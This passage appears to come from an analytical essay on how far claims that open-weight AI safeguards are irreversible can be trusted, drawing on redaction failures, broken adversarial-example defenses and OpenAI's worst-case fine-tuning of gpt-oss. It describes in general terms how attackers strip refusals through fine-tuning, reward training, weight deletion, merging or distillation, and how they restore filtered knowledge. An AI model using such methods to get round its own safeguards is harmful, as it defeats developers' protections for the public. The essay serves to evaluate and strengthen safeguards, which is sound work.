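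Whether these results count as failures depends on what the publisher promised. A promise that nobody can identify anyone fails in every row of the table, but the weaker promise that an attacker will rarely find a given person holds in the first two rows and fails in the last two. Much of the dispute comes from this difference, since El Emam and Arbuckle defend the weaker promise and Narayanan and Felten attack the stronger one.

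For an open-weight model, the modest promise is of little use. Every downloaded copy is the same file, so an attack that removes the safeguard from one copy will work on every other copy, and the attacker can share the altered version. The comparison with a car's security system fits such a model better than it fits a set of patient records.

### Nine defenses of image classifiers

The closest precedent for AI safeguards comes from AI research itself. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels can make an image classifier, a model that labels pictures, mistake a cat for a truck. An attacker with access to the model can find these changes by calculating how much each pixel affects the classifier's error (the gradient) and adjusting the pixels accordingly. Researchers have proposed many defenses, usually with tests that appeared to show they worked.

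In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model but had no proof. Seven of them worked by making the model's gradients useless to attackers. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits on pixel changes specified for each defense.

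A defense can hide the slopes without removing any of the harmful pictures. Suppose a classifier's "cat" score rises by 0.02 for each unit of brightness in a certain pixel, and the defense rounds brightness to the nearest 10 before classifying the picture. Changing the pixel from 132 to 133 has no effect, because both round to 130, so the attacker measures a slope of zero and the standard attack gets stuck. The attacker gets past this by calculating the slope as if there were no rounding, finding 0.02, and raising the brightness until it passes 135 and rounds to 140. SpecDef has a similar weakness, because it makes a model's weights hard to train but leaves its knowledge intact.

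The conference's reviewers had already picked these defenses, so Athalye and colleagues could not have chosen them for being weak. But Athalye and colleagues left out two defenses that had proofs, so the count does not cover defenses of that kind. The two defenses that did not depend on hidden slopes both used adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures. Under attack, one still labeled 47% of pictures correctly and the other 15%.

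Later developers knew about these failures and tested their defenses more carefully. In 2018 about a third of new defenses had faced attacks designed specifically against them, and by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked 13 recent defenses and got past every one. They selected defenses to illustrate different ideas, not to form a complete set, but they reported every defense they selected. They needed no new techniques. Many developers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to the new defense.

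These two series support the first premise better than the privacy cases do, because we know how many claims the attackers tested. They also suggest that developers who test their own work can miss attacks that outsiders find, even when the developers know about past failures.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still holds up in tests, though it scales poorly and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Some defenses have proofs, but these usually cover only changes too small for a person to notice. Both kinds of protection assume that the attacker can make only small changes to a picture. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit changes to the weights in this way, so even the approaches that worked for classifiers may fail for open-weight models. TAR, which also trains against simulated attacks, has not held up as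 well as adversarial training has for classifiers.

### Mistakes in use

El Emam and Arbuckle blame many failures on carelessness, and some were easy to prevent. Whoever redacted the Epstein filing could have deleted the text under the bars, and the taxi commission could have given each driver a random number. Narayanan and colleagues add that security experts had warned against simple hashing for years before the taxi release.

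But carelessness does not explain the failures of the 2010 census tables or the classifier defenses, because the experts involved followed the accepted practice of their field. It also does not explain the exposure of taxi passengers, because nobody knew how to hide the trips while keeping them useful for research.

We have a rough idea of how often redaction fails. Freedom to Tinker's *Studying the Frequency of Redaction Failures in PACER* (2011) describes a search of 1.8 million US court documents. About 2,000 contained redaction boxes, and in 194 of those, roughly 10%, the text was still underneath. The documents were not a random sample. The search covered only this flaw, so it would have missed names that a reader could work out from the width of the gap. According to CITP Blog's *What Gets Redacted in Pacer?* (2011), about two thirds of all redactions replaced the text with a row of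 Xs, which leaves no text underneath.

The cause of a failure matters to someone who is choosing a method. It makes no difference to someone whose name is under the box, because the claim they rely on covers both the method and its use:

chance that the claim is true = chance that the method is sound × chance that someone used it correctly.

If black redaction boxes always worked when applied correctly, but people misapplied them one time in ten, a reader should be only 90% confident that a given box is secure. If the reader were also only 80% sure that the method works when applied correctly, that confidence would fall to 72%.

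Poor use can weaken even a mathematical guarantee. Narayanan and Shmatikov cite research that found Apple's version of differential privacy allowed an *ε* of 16 per day. At that setting, the guarantee was almost worthless even though the mathematics was correct, because one day's data could multiply an attacker's odds by up to 8.9 million.

AI developers can also misapply a safeguard, for example by running a filter on only part of the training data. Past mistakes are therefore a fair reason to doubt a claim that no outsider has checked, but a much weaker one once someone has looked for the particular mistake. Anyone can check a redaction box in a digital document by trying to copy and paste the text under it, and an outsider with a model's weights can check whether a short fine-tuning run brings back what the developer says is gone.

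### How models differ from released data

The third premise is the hardest to assess, because models differ from documents in ways that push in both directions.

An attacker either has someone's name or does not, but a model can partly recover an ability, and partial recovery may not be enough. If a laboratory procedure has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a retrained model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete the procedure only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. Benchmark scores can therefore exaggerate how much of a dangerous ability an attacker has regained. Barth-Jones criticized a similar confusion in privacy research in slides published by Data & Society (2020), arguing that researchers often fail to distinguish a unique record from one that an attacker can link to a name.

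It is also harder to check a model's output than a guess at redacted information. An attacker can compare a guessed door code with the pixelated picture, but may need a laboratory to find out whether a model's instructions work. This helps the safeguard, though less against an expert who can spot and correct the model's errors.

**An attacker can run and retrain a model.** This difference favors the attacker. With the taxi hashes, a nearly correct guess gave no clue to the right answer, while pixelated text can be checked one letter at a time. A model's weights give an attacker the most guidance, because each training step calculates which way to adjust every weight to get closer to the behavior the attacker wants. The attacker can then run the model to see whether the change worked.

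**People can teach a model public knowledge that its developer removed.** Once a publisher has destroyed every copy of a redacted name, nobody can restore it without learning it elsewhere. But much of what a developer removes from a model remains in libraries and online databases. This weakens any promise about what a released model will never be able to do. The material's availability may also limit the harm, because an attacker who can find it could have read it without the model.

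Safety fine-tuning changes what a model tends to do. An attacker who wants to reverse it does not have to discover any hidden fact, because they already know that they want the model to answer. The strongest argument that a redaction is irreversible is that the information is gone, and no equivalent argument exists for refusals. The record of broken redactions is therefore probably too optimistic a guide to how well refusals last in open-weight models.

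**The developer can withdraw a closed model.** Narayanan and Felten argue that fixing flaws as people find them does not work for published data, because people who already have the old version will keep it. It does work for a model that users can reach only through the developer's servers. This favors the safeguard, but the advantage comes from controlling access, which data holders can also do. The Commission also imposed contracts, audits and a separate computing environment on the companies that receive Google's search data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* reports that researchers have described no additional methods of re-identification for settings where the data holder controls access and prevents linking to other data. Failures of public releases are therefore poor evidence about closed models, unless someone steals the weights.

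An old model loses much of its value to an attacker once better ones are available, so a safeguard that holds for three years may be good enough. Anonymization that protected a medical record for only three years would be a failure, because a diagnosis can embarrass a patient for decades.

The analogy is therefore strongest for open-weight models whose knowledge has been suppressed, because an attacker can search the weights for traces much as they would search a badly redacted file. It is weakest when the knowledge was filtered out of the training data and is hard to find elsewhere, because the weights should contain few traces of it and the attacker has to supply what is missing.

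### Teaching a model a text it never saw

Suppose a developer keeps a technical manual out of a model's training data, then releases the weights. Someone who has the manual trains the model on it, and a day later the model can answer questions about it. It is not obvious whether this person has undone a safeguard.

The comparison with redaction suggests that an attacker who adds a manual's contents to a model has not undone the safeguard that kept them out. Someone who already knows a blacked-out name and writes it back on the page has not reversed the redaction, because they did not learn the name from the page. Likewise, the attacker learned nothing about the manual from the model's weights. If the developer claimed only that the model contained nothing from the manual, that claim is still true.

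Someone who already knows a redacted name learns nothing by writing it back into the document, but someone who trains a model on a manual may get more help from it than the manual alone would give. The model can combine the manual with the rest of its training data, explain difficult passages and suggest what went wrong when a step fails. If the developer had promised that nobody could make the model help with the subject, this training would have proved the promise false within a day.

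We can measure the filter's effect by the extra work it made for the attacker. An unfiltered model would already have learned the manual's contents, so with the filter, the attacker had to find a copy and spend a day training the model on it. Finding a copy could take years if the manual is secret, but if it is on a public website, the filter delayed the attacker by about a day. The delay may have been even shorter if the attacker could have pasted the relevant pages into the prompt, since the filtered models in Deep Ignorance could use papers that were not in their training data.

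The protein models are a harder case. Training the filtered model on permitted data alone closed more than half of its gap in predictions for viral proteins, so the comparison with writing in a known name no longer fits. One could still accurately claim that the viral sequences were absent from its training, but not that it needed them to regain much of the ability.

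## How much confidence a claim of irreversibility deserves

Many claims about safeguards are so vague that a reader can't tell whether the developer is making a promise about what a model contains or about what anyone could make it do. The reader has to establish which is meant before weighing the evidence.

### Stating a claim that a test could contradict

The claim "Nobody can remove this model's biosecurity safeguard" is too vague to test until the developer answers six questions. The answers here are invented.

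| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the safeguard protect? | The model scores below 35% on a named set of 1,000 biology questions with four options each |
| Against whom? | A team of up to five experienced machine learning engineers |
| With what access? | The full weights and a description of how the safeguard works |
| With what data? | Anything published before the model's release |
| With what budget? | $100,000 of computing time |
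| Until when? | The end of 2028 |

Anyone can now try to prove the developer wrong. A team would succeed by reaching 50% on those questions for $20,000, but not if it had to spend $2 million.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* words one of its claims about its method, TAR, fairly carefully. Its conclusion calls the method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", and the last three words limit the claim to the attacks that were tried. The paper also states that adversaries "cannot remove" the safeguards within hundreds of steps, which covers every attack of that length, including untried ones. A new attack can disprove this broader claim without disproving the narrower one.

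The answer to "against whom?" needs particular care when the weights are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the AI safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of attacker:

- ordinary users with ready-made tools
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams
- organizations with resources comparable to the developer's

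A professional team can remove a safeguard and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Even if a developer is right that ordinary users can't remove the safeguard themselves, those users could still have an unprotected model within a week. When developers claim that an open-weight model's safeguard can't be removed, they should specify the most capable attacker who might share the result.

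A precise claim can still be uncertain. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing checks on unlearning give only probabilistic guarantees, while the law treats deletion as either done or not done. A developer should therefore also state how confident it is in the claim.

### What a run of failed attacks shows

Developers usually support a claim that a safeguard cannot be undone by reporting attacks that failed. Doctors face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an operation that has never gone badly wrong. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its chance of happening in any one trial is at most about 3/*n*.

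To see why, suppose each attack succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 failed attacks, the limit is 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

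Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published reports of keyhole surgery in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They criticized surgeons who had recommended a technique on the strength of one small series.

A limit of 1% is less reassuring for an AI safeguard than for an operation, because attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed.

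The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a developer's 300 attacks are really six methods with 50 settings each, and all the settings of a method fail for the same reason. The developer then has six independent trials, and the exact formula gives a limit of 39% instead of 1%. Most sets of attacks probably fall between these extremes. Casper and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know in general which attack settings are redundant, so nobody can say how many independent trials 300 attacks amount to.

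Even independent attacks may not represent what a real attacker would do, because an attacker can read about the safeguard and choose a method that its developer did not test. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards that resist some kinds of tampering can fail against others, and that tests have concentrated on fine-tuning. Attackers can also delete some of a model's weights, merge the model with another or use its outputs to train a new one.

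More sophisticated statistics do not remove this problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to limit the chance that an AI system's next task will reveal a kind of failure that testers have not seen. The developer can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough. The basic guarantee requires independent test tasks drawn from the same conditions as real use, though an extension allows for known differences between the two. The method suits accidents in ordinary use, where a developer can sample past requests, but nobody can randomly sample the attacks that people will invent over the next five years.

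*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) gives a similar warning about certificates that put an upper limit on the chance that an AI agent will complete a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. The main danger is that people will treat these certificates as unconditional safety claims, when they depend on assumptions that audits do not test. Changing those assumptions can greatly change the result.

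The rule of three also leaves out what people knew before the trials. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) discuss a new dye for medical imaging that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's known rate of 0.15%. If doctors had good reason to expect the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, 1.8% would be far too pessimistic. Winkler and colleagues calculated a limit of 0.11% by starting from such an expectation.

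A cautious upper limit on an error rate can lead to a less cautious decision. One researcher's newborn daughter was the first to test positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. The researchers' own estimate, which also drew on medical experts' knowledge of the test, put that chance at about 5%. They recommend using the best available estimate in such calculations and being open about its uncertainty.

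### Updating confidence after a test

Many AI safeguards have failed when outsiders tested them, which often makes a new claim that a safeguard cannot be undone less believable. A reader can use that history to estimate how likely the claim is to be true, then update the estimate based on the new result.

Suppose the developers of 100 new safeguards all make the same precise claim, and it is true for 20 of the safeguards. Before any test, a reader should be 20% confident that the claim is true for one of these safeguards picked at random.

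An outside team now runs a test that breaks 70% of weak safeguards and none of the sound ones. Of the 80 weak safeguards, 24 survive, along with all 20 sound ones. A survivor is therefore sound with probability 20/44, or 45%. If the test had broken only 20% of weak safeguards, 64 of them would have survived, and the probability would be 20/84, or 24%. In general,

confidence after the test = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*),

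where *c* is the confidence before the test and *s* is the share of weak safeguards that survive it.

| What the safeguard has survived | Weak safeguards left, out of 80 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 80 | 20% |
| A test that breaks 20% of weak safeguards | 64 | 24% |
| A test that breaks 70% of weak safeguards | 24 | 45% |
| The same 70% test, run twice | 24 | 45% |
| The 70% test, then a similar one that breaks 30% of the remaining weak safeguards | about 17 | 54% |
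| Two independent tests that each break 70% | about 7 | 74% |

Repeating the same test adds nothing, because the 24 weak safeguards that survived it once would survive it again. A second test helps to the extent that it breaks safeguards the first one missed. It would take between five and six independent tests of the weaker kind to match one of the stronger kind, so many failed weak attacks may be less evidence of irreversibility than one failed strong attack.

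Researchers can find out how strong a test is by trying it on safeguards they know to be weak, much as Deeb and Roger tried theirs on a model they knew still contained invented birthdays. If a developer reports that an attack failed on its new safeguard but broke seven of ten older ones with known weaknesses, the failure is some evidence that the new safeguard is stronger. If nobody has ever seen the attack succeed, it may have failed because it doesn't work on any safeguard.

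A test that broke old safeguards may still work less well against a new one, because the developer may have designed the new safeguard to resist that attack. Song and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained models to do well on their own unlearning audit.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If a safeguard survives one test that breaks 70% of weak safeguards, a reader's estimate that the claim is true rises from 5% to 15%, or from 50% to 77%. Readers cannot get the right starting estimate from a list of famous failures, but two readers who state theirs can see whether they disagree about the test or about where they started.

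A successful attack is much easier to interpret than a failed one. If someone breaks the safeguard within the claim's stated limits, the claim is false, no matter how many earlier attacks failed.

### How confidence falls over time

All of these figures describe a safeguard on the day of the test. Suppose it holds on that day, but there is a 10% chance each year that someone will find a way to break it. The chance that it lasts five years is

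0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59.

A reader who was 74% confident in the safeguard on the day of release should be only about 43% confident that it will still hold five years later.

A steady 10% is a simplification. The yearly chance that the safeguard is broken might fall as people lose interest in an old model, or rise as attack methods improve and computing gets cheaper. If it started at 10% and rose by five percentage points a year, the safeguard would have only a 32% chance of lasting five years.

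If someone breaks the safeguard of an open-weight model, the developer cannot repair the copies that people already have, and there may be a great many. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes open release as one-directional, because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot make public weights private again. A developer that is unsure about a safeguard therefore has a reason to wait. If researchers break the safeguard during the delay, the developer can repair it or keep the weights private.

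Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages for this kind of reason. According to the framework, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more people could use it through the company's servers, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Each stage can reveal only the weaknesses that its users can exploit. People who can send requests to a model but cannot change its weights will not find out how well it resists fine-tuning, so testers need access to the weights before the company publishes them.

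### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can also assume that attackers will remove the safeguards, and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

OpenAI assumed the attacker was a technically skilled group that could collect specialist training data and spend millions of dollars on computing time, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. To remove the model's refusals, OpenAI trained it further, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI was therefore not relying on any claim that the refusals would last.

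For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions and laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes to find. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions. They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

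On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. On four tests from the nonprofit SecureBio, the fine-tuned model and o3 were about equal on average. Fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking, which remained worse than o3's. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed these results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, and found that on most tests another open-weight model already scored as well or nearly as well.

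This is a much better basis for a decision than counting how often the released model refuses, because it examines the model an attacker would use. But the conclusion that the model stayed below High still rests on failed attempts to raise it to that level. Those attempts show that an attacker can make the model *at least* this capable. A better attacker might get further, and an attacker in 2028 will have the same weights and probably better methods. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist datasets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also did not try training the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

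Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models but fine-tuned only gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from the others. This makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, which errs on the side of caution.

Developers who judge each release by comparing it with existing models can also approve a series of releases that together add a great deal of risk. Suppose each new open-weight model is 5% more capable than the best one before it, on some scale of dangerous ability. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the best model is 63% more capable than at the start. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute level of risk.

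### The burden of proof and the cost of withholding

OpenAI could afford a test with a budget in the millions. Many developers and data holders cannot or will not run one like it, so someone has to decide what to do when there is little evidence either way.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that the burden of proof for data releases should fall on the publisher. Currently, they say, a publisher removes names and similar details, and critics must then show that the remaining data can identify people. The publisher's defenders ask whether the method resists known attacks, but in the paper's view they should ask for evidence that it will resist unknown ones. Narayanan and colleagues would require publishers to justify making such data fully public and to limit each release to the smallest audience likely to produce the intended benefit. They would not require proof that the risk is zero.

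Withholding data also has drawbacks. In *Tragedy of the Data Commons* (2011), the legal scholar Jane Yakowitz argued that properly anonymized data is extremely valuable for research, that the risks had rarely if ever materialized, and that fear of them threatened a public resource. Narayanan and colleagues accept that losing medical advances is a real risk. They cite Cass Sunstein's objection that a strict rule against uncertain risks would forbid every choice, including doing nothing. They propose changing what publishers do by default instead of banning releases.

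Defenders of open-weight models make a similar case. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that organizations can run such models on their own computers when sensitive data must stay on site, and can adapt them to languages that large companies neglect. It cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. Public weights also let outsiders check safety claims. TamperBench depended on public weights, as did the tests Rosati and colleagues used to challenge the evidence for filtering.

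A developer can provide some of these benefits without publishing the weights, for example by giving vetted researchers access to test the safeguards. This would not help a small company that wants to run the model privately, and it would let the developer choose its own critics.

How much confidence a release needs depends on what is at stake. As a rough rule, releasing a model is worthwhile if

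benefit > chance that the safeguard fails × extra harm if it does.

Suppose the benefit of release is worth 10 units and a safeguard failure would cause 100 units of extra harm. The developer then needs to be more than 90% confident that the safeguard will hold, so the 43% from the earlier example would be far too low. But if equally capable models are already available and a failure would add only 8 units of harm, the release is worthwhile even if the safeguard is certain to fail. OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models relies on this kind of reasoning.

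If a failure would cause 10,000 units of harm, the developer needs more than 99.9% confidence. Raising confidence to that level from 20% would require the safeguard to survive seven independent tests that each break 70% of weak safeguards, and to keep holding for as long as people used the model. No safeguard for open-weight models has a record like that. For harms on this scale, a developer that had to prove its safeguard irreversible would in practice not release the weights. If critics had to prove it reversible, the developer would release them and find out later whether the safeguard held. A developer that waits can still release the weights when better evidence arrives, but the people who would have benefited in the meantime cannot get that time back.
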